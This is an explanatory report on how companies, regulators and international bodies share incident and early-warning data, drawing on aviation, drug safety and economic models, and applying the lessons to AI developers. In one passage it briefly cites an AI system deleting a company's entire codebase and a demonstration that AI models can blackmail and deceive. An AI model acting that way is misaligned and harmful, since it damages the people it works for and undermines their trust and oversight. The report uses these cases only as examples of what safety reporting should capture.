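# Sharing incident and early-warning data among companies, civil society and international bodies

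## What incident and early-warning data are, and why competitors hesitate to share them

Incident and early-warning data are records of how a technology has failed, nearly failed or might fail. The company that makes or runs the technology usually gets these data first. Airlines receive reports from pilots, drug makers receive them from doctors, and AI companies find problems in their own tests and their users' logs. Other companies with similar systems face similar failures, so they could use the same data, as could regulators, researchers and international bodies. Aviation, medicine, public health and cybersecurity all have arrangements for sharing such data, some of them decades old. The arrangements for AI are recent, and their design is still in dispute.

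### TWA flight 514

On 1 December 1974 Trans World Airlines flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington's National Airport, diverted to nearby Dulles because of high crosswinds. The controller cleared it for the approach 44 nautical miles out without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took the clearance as permission to descend to 1,800 feet at once. The aircraft hit the western slope of Mount Weather, Virginia, at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people aboard. *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed the crew's decision to descend and traced that decision to unclear air traffic control procedures. The report also described a nearly identical descent about six weeks earlier.

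The NTSB did not name the airline on that earlier flight, but NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) identifies it as United. The United crew had also descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, before reaching the point where that altitude became safe, and had landed without trouble. They then rechecked the chart, saw their mistake and reported it to a company programme. United had started the programme that January, accepting anonymous reports and promising not to punish anyone for them.

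A United representative spoke to staff of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, at the Dulles tower, and came away believing that controllers would in future withhold this clearance until a flight was about 30 miles from the airport. The airline showed the chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly, and concluded that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA. It then warned its own crews in a notice that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them responsible for their own altitude. According to NASA, the industry had no accepted way to get such a warning to everyone else.

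Other organizations had some of the same information. TWA wrote to the FAA in July 1970 that the confusion over such clearances was potentially disastrous, and the US Air Force had also corresponded with the agency about it. The FAA cautioned its controllers that December but cancelled the caution six months later.

United's staff tested the chart on a handful of their own pilots and were reassured by the result. The FAA had no formal system for pilots or controllers to report hazards of this kind, and witnesses told the NTSB that people withheld reports because they feared punishment. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that United kept quiet to gain an advantage over TWA. Commercial rivalry is an obstacle to sharing, but here the lack of a reporting channel and the fear of punishment were enough to prevent it. The crash led to the confidential reporting system that NASA has run for the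 FAA since 1976.

### Incidents, near misses and early warnings

An incident is an event in which a product or system causes harm or exceeds a limit it was meant to stay within. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Early-warning data are information available before harm occurs: reports of near misses, newly discovered flaws and threats, and findings that a system has a dangerous capability.

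*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists a case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code, which is an incident. If an engineer had cancelled the command in time, this would have been a near miss. The paper also cites a demonstration that AI models are capable of blackmail and deception. A finding like this is early-warning data because developers can learn from it what to guard against before anyone is hurt.

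Laws and reporting schemes draw these lines in different places. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents and divide the path to harm into stages, starting with a hazard, which is a flaw in the system. The hazard becomes a "situation" when the system operates in an environment where the flaw matters, and the situation may then lead to a near miss or a harmful event. At Dulles, the ambiguous phrase was the hazard, and issuing it to a flight over high ground far from the airport created the situation. United had a near miss, and TWA had an accident. People who collected only accident reports would not have learned about the phrase until the TWA accident.

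### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of six large AI developers, published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* in May 2026. The paper uses four dimensions to distinguish these three activities, which people often speak of as if they were one.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
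|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Several ways at once | One way, usually from company to authority | Varies with the case |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Letting authorities know and oversee | Containing the damage and repairing it |
| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and those affected |

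Suppose an AI agent damages a hospital's computer network. The developer responds to the incident by switching the agent off, helping to restore the network and warning other customers. It reports the incident by notifying the regulator by the legal deadline. It shares incident data by telling other developers which input made the agent misbehave, so that they can test their own systems.

The distinction matters most for near misses. The Frontier Model Forum argues that these should be shared through voluntary channels, because a duty to report every anomaly would bury the serious cases and make companies wary of volunteering anything. It also warns against exchanges that expose members to new reporting duties for taking part. Such duties would fall on the Forum's own members, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow. But the witnesses in the flight 514 inquiry, who had no such interest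 in AI rules, described the same fear.

The Forum also warns that a duty to report does not give the recipient any capacity to act. The events of 1970 illustrate this too, because TWA told the regulator about the problem in writing more than four years before the crash.

### Three tasks and three kinds of party

Every arrangement for handling such data has to divide collection, analysis and response among its members. Collection is receiving the data, analysis is working out what they mean, and response is acting on the findings, which here includes fixing a flaw before it has hurt anyone. Three groups can take on these tasks: companies, independent monitors, and public authorities (governments and intergovernmental bodies).

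Companies see the most, because an AI developer has its own training records, test results and user logs. It can also change or withdraw the product the same day. But it doesn't see anyone else's failures. United's pilots read the chart correctly, so from inside United the problem looked solved.

Independent monitors, such as research institutes, charities and groups that run public databases, can compare cases across companies and publish what they find, but they cannot compel anyone to hand over data. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues noted in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that the AI Incident Database, a public collection with more than 2,000 reports at the time, recorded tangible harms from deployed systems but did not track near misses. Wei and Heim add that such databases often lack the detail needed to learn from a case and have yet to win the support of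 industry and government.

Governments can demand information and order a company to stop, which neither of the other groups can do. Intergovernmental bodies can warn many countries at once, though they usually depend on their member states for enforcement. Legal power alone does not make a government body a good recipient of safety data. Kolt and colleagues say such a body must keep the data secure, understand them, have the resources and authority to act on them, and be independent enough to act impartially.

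Their proposal, written in part by people who had worked at Google DeepMind, also suggests how the data might be divided among the groups. Governments would receive everything, including details of current and upcoming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards, to keep commercially sensitive material from rivals. They admit that the two categories overlap, because a method for making a model behave safely may also be part of what makes it capable.

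Even a well-placed collector misses some incidents. Wei and Heim describe a study that estimated the FAA's reporting systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added detail to another 7 per cent that others had filed. Knowledge of AI failures is probably more scattered, since developers, the businesses that build on their models, and users each see a different part.

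### Why rivals hold back

Competitors can learn something about how a product works from a useful safety report. A developer that explains how an attacker got past its safeguards also reveals what those safeguards are, and a rival can copy the fix without paying for the research behind it.

Companies also worry about their reputations, because reports can leak. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two cases involving CERT, the US government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws. In January 2003, the security firm Next Generation Software Services broke with CERT, claiming that it had passed the firm's findings to third parties, including potential competitors. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list.

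Companies also worry about lawsuits and penalties. A written account of a failure is evidence that an injured customer's lawyer or a regulator may request. Wei and Heim find that few systems are meant both to teach lessons and to hold companies to account, because a company that expects a fine will not volunteer a report. Companies must also avoid breaking competition law when they exchange information with competitors.

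Even without the risk of leaks, lawsuits or fines, companies have an incentive to free ride by reading others' reports and writing none of their own. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) cites a 2002 survey in which about 48 per cent of respondents said that their company told no one after a security incident. Fewer than 10 per cent told an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a type of industry group that the US government had promoted for sharing such information. The survey is old, and its figures do not show why the companies stayed silent.

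### A worked example

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each have one safety report they can share or keep. A company that shares its report loses 3 units of value through staff time, exposure and lost advantage. The other company gains 5 units through avoided accidents and saved research.

| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 3, B gains 5 |
| A stays silent | A gains 5, B loses 3 | Neither gains |

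If B shares, A earns 5 by staying silent and 2 by sharing. If B stays silent, A earns nothing by staying silent and loses 3 by sharing. A therefore does better by staying silent whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both stay silent and earn nothing, although each would have earned 2 if both had shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result can change if the companies face the same choice round after round and one breach ends the exchange for good. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company places on the next round compared with this one. It is lower for a company that is impatient or doubts there will be a next round. Steady sharing earns 2 each round, worth 2/(1 − w) in total, while a breach earns 5 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing therefore lasts only if 2/(1 − w) is at least 5, so w must be at least 3/5. For any cost and benefit, the threshold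 is the cost divided by the benefit.

Reducing what a company loses by sharing is therefore a direct way to keep an exchange going. If legal protection and the removal of names cut that loss from 3 to 1, the threshold falls from 3/5 to 1/5, and even a fairly impatient company will keep sharing.

This arithmetic holds only if each company can tell when the other has held something back. In practice, a company with nothing to report looks much like one that is hiding a report. If a breach goes unnoticed half the time, and the exchange then continues, the threshold rises from 3/5 to 3/4. Audits, or any outside source that would reveal an unreported failure, are therefore valuable. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that contribute information should receive any. This rule would cut off a company that withholds information, but it also depends on someone noticing the breach.

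A company may also suffer from a rival's accident, because customers may abandon the whole class of product or a government may halt the whole industry. If A's report would prevent an accident at B that would cost A 4, sharing leaves A better off by 1 (the 4 saved, less the 3 spent) whatever B does, so A will share even without an agreement. A may instead gain from B's accident. If the accident would send A customers worth 1, the true cost of A's report is 4, and if B's true cost is also 4, the threshold rises to 4/5.

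### Two economic models

Gordon and colleagues studied a more detailed version of the problem, in cybersecurity. Two firms each protect one set of data. Firm 1 loses a fixed sum L if attackers breach its data, and it chooses its security spending x₁ to minimise the expected loss plus the spending:

P(x₁, θ₂x₂) · L + x₁

P is the probability of a breach. It falls as firm 1 spends more, and as firm 2 spends more (x₂) and shares a larger portion (θ₂) of what it has learnt. Firm 2 faces the same problem with the roles reversed.

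The paper first assumes that someone can enforce sharing at no cost. In the simplest case, shared knowledge directly replaces a firm's own spending. If each firm would spend 10 alone, and each must share half of what it learns, each spends about 6.7 and receives the equivalent of 3.3 from the other. Both are exactly as secure as before, for a third less money. In other cases security can rise or fall. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its risk of a breach rises from about 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. The firm is still better off because it saves more than it loses from the added risk. Firms may therefore use shared information to cut costs, even when sharing is promoted as a way to make systems safer.

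Enforced sharing does not stop free riding either. Each firm ignores how its security spending benefits the other, so at least one of them spends less than would be best for the two together. In the model, when each firm decides how much to share, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything. Sharing information has no direct cost here, unlike in the worked example. Firms still withhold it because the more firm 1 shares, the less firm 2 needs to spend on its own security, and the less firm 2 can then offer in return.

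The paper proposes charging each firm for the other's losses, less a fixed subsidy, so that it treats those losses as its own. To set the charge, the organiser would have to know every firm's risks and potential losses, which the paper acknowledges is an extreme assumption. It mentions subsidies tied to sharing, subsidised insurance and regulation as alternatives, but does not work them out.

Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out competition, so in their model neither firm gains or loses customers when the other suffers a breach. Gal-Or and Ghose instead model two firms that sell competing products. Each firm chooses how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then both set prices. Sharing exposes a firm to leaks, which drive its customers away. But it also makes buyers more confident in the other firm's security, which raises demand for that firm's product.

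A firm can gain from sharing information that strengthens a rival's demand, because the rival then raises its price and the sharer can charge more too. The paper finds that firms share more when their products are closer substitutes, since they then have more to gain from softer price competition. Sharing also increases with the size of the firms, and when one firm shares more, the other responds by sharing more as well.

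On this account, close rivals should be the most willing to share, which is nearly the opposite of what the fear of copying would suggest. But the result depends on a strong condition, that a firm's openness raises demand for its rival's product. If it lowers that demand, neither firm shares anything. Firms also share less if sharing cuts the rival's unit costs, because the rival can then undercut them. Whether buyers of AI services would trust one developer more because another had shared its failures is an open question, and the answer determines whether the model predicts that AI developers will share.

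Even in the favourable case, the firms share less than would be best for society or for their joint profits. The paper therefore recommends that governments encourage coordination on security, provided the firms do not use their meetings to fix prices.

Neither paper tests its model against data, and both call for empirical work. Both models assume that two firms interact only once, so neither firm can punish a breach in a later round, whereas repetition is what sustains sharing in the worked example. Gal-Or and Ghose leave unequal firms for later study, but their preliminary finding is that the firm better able to use shared information may have less reason to share its own. That would be a problem for AI, where the most capable developers probably have the most to report. Neither model includes regulators' fines or the individual employee who decides whether to report at all, the kind of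 person witnesses described in the flight 514 inquiry.

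## Aviation: confidential reports held by a neutral body

The FAA opened a voluntary reporting programme in the spring of 1975, a few months after the crash of TWA flight 514. But pilots who reported a mistake were confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from an American pilots' association, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would put people off and asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA has no power to punish pilots or airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, with NASA running it and the FAA funding it, as they still do.

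### A report's path through ASRS

Suppose a first officer misreads a chart, descends too early and lands safely, much as the United crew did in 1974. She can report this to NASA through its website or by post. She can also report it to her airline's own safety programme, which may pass a copy to NASA. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA circular that sets out the rules, describes a form with an identification strip that keeps her name and contact details separate from her account of the event.

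According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still on them.

A misread chart is neither a crime nor an accident, so the report stays within ASRS. The analysts group it with any other reports of the same event and decide whether to study it in full. If they do, one of them may call the first officer to ask, for example, which part of the chart misled her. They add her answers, code the event under standard categories and delete her name. According to NASA (2021), they also delete the airline's name and any revealing details of the flight. NASA returns the strip to her as a receipt and keeps no copy. NASA puts the finished record in a public database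 and destroys the original report.

This protection limits what people can learn from the reports. Once NASA has returned the identification strip, it can't ask the reporter anything more. A reader of the database also can't tell whether ten reports of misread charts came from one airline or from ten.

ASRS analysts can send urgent warnings without waiting for reports to enter the database. If a chart is wrong, they can send a de-identified alert to whoever can correct it. In 2023 they told the FAA that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and the FAA replied that it should have the charts corrected by 5 October. NASA could not have ordered the correction, because ASRS has no authority to fix problems itself.

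NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, more than 400 for each working day, bringing the total since 1976 to about 2.07 million. From 2014 through 2023 it received about 928,000 reports and issued about 1,560 alerts, about one for every 600 reports. Many of the other reports are useful only when someone searches the database for patterns. Over the same ten years, NASA's staff carried out 58 such searches for the FAA, 43 for airlines and 34 for the NTSB. Anyone can also search the database online.

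### What the reporter gets in return

The FAA promises not to use an ASRS report in any enforcement action, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. It may still learn of the early descent from another source, such as radar, and find that the first officer broke the rules. Even then, FAA policy is not to fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
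- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacks the competence or qualifications for her job;
- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years; and
- she can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip gives her that proof. The deadline also encourages her to report before she learns whether anyone else noticed. Air traffic controllers have separate terms, under a programme run by the FAA itself.

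According to the circular, no breach of confidentiality has occurred under NASA's management. This is the sponsor's own account, but reporting has grown steadily from about 400 reports a month early on to more than 8,800 a month in 2023, which suggests that pilots believe it.

ASRS takes reports from individuals. A pilot can file without the airline's consent, so NASA never had to persuade competing airlines to share anything. Britain set up a similar scheme in 1982 and Canada in 1985, and SAFE, a new exchange for AI companies, takes ASRS as a model. But an exchange among companies also has to persuade the companies to take part, which American aviation did separately and much later.

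### Airlines pool their flight data

Flight recorders also log events that pilots miss and therefore cannot report. Airlines had long kept these recordings to themselves. In 2007 the FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), in which airlines pool recorder data and their employees' voluntary reports. Analysts combine these with radar, weather and airport data.

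The MITRE Corporation, a not-for-profit that runs research centres for the US government, holds the data. Business Aviation Insider's *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017) notes that the FAA pays for the programme. ASIAS's *About* sets out the terms. Each airline still owns the data it submits, and no other member can open it directly. Members may use the pooled information only to find, monitor and reduce system-wide safety problems, and nobody may use it to punish. The United States Aerospace Safety Team is responsible for protecting the members' trust and checking that each analysis is sound.

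Since 2010, airlines have also been able to compare themselves with the rest of the industry. Suppose an airline's crews make badly aligned approaches on 30 of every 10,000 flights, and the rate across all members is 20 per 10,000. The airline learns that it is doing worse than average, which its own records could not have shown, and can look for the cause. The comparison does not identify which rivals are doing better.

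Membership is free, but only for organisations that share data. Kolt and colleagues propose the same condition for AI developers. Withholding is probably easier to notice with recorder data than with written reports, because an airline that stops sending recorder data leaves a gap.

ASIAS grew from 7 members in 2007 to more than 275 in 2025. It now lists 45 commercial airlines, 161 operators of private and on-demand flights, 17 helicopter operators and four manufacturers, along with universities, flight schools, trade groups and government bodies.

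### ICAO's rules on investigation and data protection

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, writes standards that its member states are expected to put into their own law. A state that departs from a standard must notify ICAO. ICAO runs neither system and does not investigate crashes.

The standards are in annexes to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Annex 13 covers investigations and makes preventing accidents, not assigning blame, their only purpose. Under the annex, investigators should also publish a final report within twelve months if possible (Wood, 2026, *NTSB Final Report*).

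Annex 19, on safety management, requires states to set up voluntary reporting systems and to protect the data they gather. In general, a state may not use these data in disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings against employees or organisations, release them to the public, or use them for anything except safety. A competent authority can make an exception if the facts point to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime. It can also make one if the data are needed by a court or for a safety measure and the benefit of release outweighs the damage to future reporting.

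Unlike the ASRS waiver, these rules protect companies as well as individuals. They leave the balancing to each state's authorities, so a pilot or an airline may get more protection in one country than in another.

### Evidence that sharing makes flying safer

Commercial flying in the United States had already become much safer by the time ASIAS began. In the autumn of 2007 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry group founded ten years earlier, reported that the rate of fatal accidents had fallen by 83 per cent. ASIAS dates its founding to the same season, so it cannot have caused that decline. These dates do not support McCollum's claim, in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, an article on MITRE's website, that the programme has transformed aviation safety. ASRS was running throughout the period, but cockpit warning systems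 and training were also improving, and the overall figure can't separate their effects.

The evidence for particular changes is better. ASIAS analysts finished a study of terrain warnings in 2008, and after seeing it the Safety Team adopted three measures to keep aircraft from flying into high ground. By its own count, ASIAS has produced studies that led to 24 voluntary safety measures and three published safety alerts. These figures do not measure how many accidents were avoided.

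The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) has reviewed ASIAS twice, but neither review set out to measure the programme's effect on accidents. For the first review, DOT OIG (2013) surveyed FAA field offices and visited airlines and MITRE. ASIAS by then received confidential voluntary data covering 95 per cent of scheduled airline operations, but DOT OIG judged that the FAA was still years away from using it to predict risks. The FAA's own safety inspectors also had limited access to the confidential data. Airlines would probably share less without that restriction, because the inspectors who oversee them could then read everything.

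Congress ordered the second review in 2018, and DOT OIG again found progress, with work remaining. According to an HSToday news report on the review, 41 airlines were contributing to ASIAS by September 2020, and the FAA calculated that they accounted for 99 per cent of airline operations. ASIAS therefore had nearly complete airline coverage more than four years before the worst American airline accident in over two decades.

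### The collision near Washington National, 29 January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet with 64 people aboard, was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when it collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River. Everyone on the jet and the three soldiers in the helicopter died. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) told Congress that the helicopter crew had twice said they could see the jet and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and that the controller had agreed both times.

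The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the river that passed under the approach to runway 33. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter over the east bank at 200 feet, the top of the route, would have been only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent path. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

Plenty of data pointed to the danger. ASIAS analysts reviewed 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. They found 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of these occasions, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Radar alone can't show how many of the 15,214 were dangerous, because a helicopter crew may have had the airliner in sight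 and kept clear of it, as the rules allowed.

Several other systems held part of the picture.

| Source of data | Who could see it | Close encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Anyone | 33 reports, 1988–2024 |
| Pilots' reports to their airlines | The airline, ASIAS | 85 reports, February 2020–October 2024 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | The FAA, ASIAS | 90 reports, March 2013–March 2024 |
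| Airliners' flight recorders | The airline, ASIAS | 78 automatic instructions to avoid a helicopter, 2021–2024 |
| Radar tracks, analysed for traffic flow | The FAA | 348 encounters within 500 feet, January 2018–February 2025 |
| Army near-miss reports | The Army | None, October 2019–February 2025 |

People filed few reports compared with what radar recorded, but they gave explanations that radar data could not provide. In reports to ASRS, controllers described the strain of handling helicopters and airliners from one position, as the controller was doing on the night of the crash. A pilot landing on runway 33 described a helicopter crew who confirmed they had the aeroplane in sight and then appeared to turn into its path. In April 2024 an airline captain reported passing about 300 feet above a helicopter that no controller had mentioned, and asked for better separation. NASA's database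 is public, so anyone at the FAA, the Army or an airline could have read these reports.

The organisations that might have combined this information told the NTSB that they had not seen the risk. PSA, the pilots' union and the controllers' union had not identified a heightened danger of collision with helicopters at the airport. ASIAS analysts had identified some risk, but over bridges farther from the runway. They had relied on records of the instructions to climb or descend that an airliner's collision-avoidance system gives its crew. To avoid false alarms, the system withholds these instructions below 900 feet during a descent, so the analysts had no such records close to the airport. The system still gives a simpler warning of nearby traffic at low altitude, but about half the airliners using the airport did not record that warning for analysis. ASIAS had started a study of midair collisions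 as early as 2008.

Comparing Washington National with the national average made the danger harder to see. Airliners near the airport received 13.9 collision-avoidance instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, against 21.7 nationally, which placed it 114th of 257 airports. The airport looked safer than most by this measure, which missed the most dangerous encounters because they happened below the altitude at which the system gives instructions.

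The Army had the least information. It did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety, and its crews had filed no near-miss reports for the area. On the stretch of Route 4 where the crash happened, 260 of 523 helicopter flights over 13 months exceeded the altitude limit at least once. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Price (2026) adds that helicopter operators did not know when their aircraft had set off an airliner's collision-avoidance system. Price also reports that the first ASIAS estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones, and that there was no standard definition of such an encounter.

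The FAA is harder to excuse. It held the radar tracks but did not routinely aggregate them. It required annual reviews of helicopter routes but could not give the NTSB a record of any for this area. In 2022 it introduced a process for studying patterns of risk across many flights, stopped it after three months for revision, and had not yet put it into use nationwide when the NTSB finished its work. According to Price, a local working group on helicopters proposed changes to Route 4 that the FAA did not adopt, and staff in the agency's air traffic arm feared retaliation for raising safety issues. So some people in the system knew about the problem but had no effective way to get it fixed.

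The NTSB determined the probable cause of the collision on 27 January 2026. Its public page on the investigation, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, first lists the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, its failure to review the routes and the available data regularly, and its failure to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. The board also blamed the air traffic system's reliance on pilots to keep their aircraft apart by sight, the helicopter crew's failure to do so, and the workload in the tower. It listed the lack of effective data sharing and analysis among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor.

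The FAA acted quickly once it decided to. It restricted the airspace immediately after the crash and removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, about six weeks later.

The NTSB has since asked the FAA to define a close encounter, publish a database of them, and notify everyone involved in a near miss while the data still exist. PSA had been waiting three to six months for its submissions to appear in ASIAS. The board also wants the inspector general to audit whether air traffic facilities share data with outsiders. These changes are sensible, but most of them improve the information without requiring anyone to respond to it by a given date.

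### Six developers instead of 45 airlines

An exchange among AI companies could copy much of this, including a custodian with no power to punish, a deadline for reports and a rule that only contributors get results. Anonymity would be harder to copy. ASIAS has 45 airlines, many of which fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so a report of a fault in a Boeing 737 could have come from any of several airlines. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, and each builds its own models, so an account of how a user got past a model's safeguards may identify the developer to anyone who knows the product, even with the name removed.

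Averages also reveal more about individual members in a small group. Suppose every member of an exchange records 10 incidents a month, and then one records 40. Among 45 members, the average rises from 10 to about 10.7, which could be mistaken for chance variation. Among six, it rises to 15. Each of the other five knows that its own figure has not changed, so it can infer that the rise came from a rival, and a recent product launch or news story may suggest which one.

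The custodian could respond by also removing dates, figures, the type of product and the method of attack. But other developers need much of that detail to test their own systems, and a warning without it may be useless to them. A group of six will therefore have to accept that members can often guess where a report came from, and rely more on rules about how they may use it. The ASIAS rule that members use the data only for safety would suit such a group better than its anonymity does, provided that someone can detect and penalise breaches.

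## Medicines: from company reports to a global database

Unlike pilots, who choose whether to report to ASRS, companies that sell medicines in the European Union or the United States must report the suspected side effects they hear about. Governments built these reporting systems after thalidomide, a sedative sold from the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The World Health Organization (WHO) started its Programme for International Drug Monitoring in 1968 so that countries could pool their reports.

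Regulators need the reports because trials miss some side effects. According to WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification*, a trial follows a relatively small number of selected people for a short time, so some effects appear only when a wider population, including people with other illnesses, takes the medicine.

### The route of one report

Suppose a man in Spain starts taking a new blood-pressure tablet and goes into hospital two weeks later with liver failure. He or his doctor can report this to the Spanish regulator or to the manufacturer. They need only suspect that the tablet was to blame.

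If the manufacturer hears first, it must send a report to EudraVigilance, the EU database run by the European Medicines Agency. According to the agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the company has 15 days to report a serious reaction like this one, counting the day it receives the news as day 0. It would have had 90 days for a non-serious reaction, such as a mild headache. The agency forwards the report to the Spanish regulator and sends a copy to the WHO programme, which received 658,743 reports this way in 2025.

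American rules also give companies 15 calendar days to report, but only for reactions that are both serious and missing from the drug's label. Companies report the rest every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. Doctors and patients may report to the company or to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, but generally don't have to. The FDA keeps the reports in its own database, FAERS.

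The Spanish report ends up in VigiBase, the WHO programme's database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre maintains in Sweden. The centre describes itself as an independent, self-funded, non-profit foundation with about 200 staff, working under an agreement between the Swedish government and the WHO. According to its *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*, each member country sets up a national centre and must regularly send its reports to Uppsala. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) counted 42.4 million reports in VigiBase at the end of 2025 and 26.3 million in FAERS.

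Each shared report names the drug but not the patient. In ASRS, by contrast, NASA deletes the airline's name. A drug database would be useless without product names, because analysts count how often each drug appears alongside each reaction.

### Who sees the reports and who can act

National centres can search VigiBase directly. Lindquist noted in *VigiBase, the WHO Global ICSR Database System* (2008) that companies, academics and other regulators had to ask Uppsala for data. The public can use the VigiAccess website, but it gives only totals. *Global pharmacovigilance overview of adverse drug reactions associated with propofol* relied on VigiAccess, so it could not examine doses, other medicines or the details of individual cases.

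The EU is more open. Its public website has offered lists of cases and individual case forms since November 2017. Companies can get more data, within limits set by an access policy, and they downloaded about 6.4 million reports in 2025.

Neither the WHO nor the Uppsala centre can change a label or withdraw a drug. In the EU, a committee of the European Medicines Agency assesses the evidence and recommends what to do. The European Commission then decides for medicines with an EU-wide authorisation, and national regulators decide for those they authorised themselves. The FDA can order a new warning or withdraw a drug's approval. American companies can also add a warning without waiting for the FDA to agree.

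### Why competing companies comply

In the two-company example at the start of this report, each company did better by staying silent. Drug law makes reporting a condition of selling, so companies that stay silent can be penalized. Sharing lowered a company's payoff by 3 in that example. If the penalty for silence is 10, a company does better to report as long as the regulator catches more than three in ten silent companies. Regulators have a fair chance of catching them, because a doctor who tells the company about a case can also tell the regulator.

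The duty to report also applies to every seller, so a company that reports honestly does not give an advantage to a rival that stays silent. A side-effect report reveals very little to competitors, who learn that someone took a named tablet and fell ill but not how to make the tablet.

Most reports that companies file arrive on time. In 2025, 1,174 companies sent reports to EudraVigilance on medicines already on sale, supplying about 86 per cent of all such reports. They met the 15-day deadline for about 97 per cent of serious reports and the 90-day deadline for about 80 per cent of the others. National regulators were slower, at 86 and 71 per cent. These rates cover only filed reports, so a company's failure to file a report does not lower them.

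Companies have contributed much less to the analysis. From February 2018 the EU ran a pilot in which companies searched EudraVigilance for signs of new side effects of selected substances. By December 2025 they had submitted 61 separate findings, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. The EU has ended the pilot and dropped the duty to submit such findings separately. It is unclear from these figures whether there were few new side effects to find or companies had little desire to find them, but the results suggest that regulators should not leave the analysis to the companies that sell the medicines.

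### Finding a signal

A signal is information suggesting that a medicine may cause a reaction and that someone should investigate. Analysts can't simply work out what share of patients had the reaction, because VigiBase has no count of the people who took each drug. They compare reports with other reports instead. If a drug and a reaction had nothing to do with each other, they would still turn up in the same report now and then. The expected number of such reports is:

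expected = (reports naming the drug × reports naming the reaction) / all reports

Take a database of 1,000,000 reports, of which 1,000 name the blood-pressure tablet and 2,000 name liver failure. The expected number naming both is 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2. Suppose the analysts find 12.

The Uppsala centre turns this comparison into a score called the information component:

information component = log₂((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5))

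Here it is log₂(12.5 / 2.5) = log₂(5), or about 2.3. A score of 0 means that the pair appears as often as expected, and the score rises by one point each time the ratio doubles.

Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts stops tiny numbers from producing huge scores. Suppose a rare drug and a rare reaction have an expected count of 0.01, and one report names both. The plain ratio is 100, which would give a score of 6.6. With 0.5 added to each count, the score is only 1.6.

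A score of 1.6 still overstates what a single report can show, so analysts also calculate a 95 per cent interval around the score and look at its lower bound. If the lower bound is above 0, chance alone is unlikely to explain the excess of reports. For the tablet, the lower bound is about 1.4, which still corresponds to more than twice the expected number of reports. For the single report, it is about −2.2, so analysts would not flag the pair.

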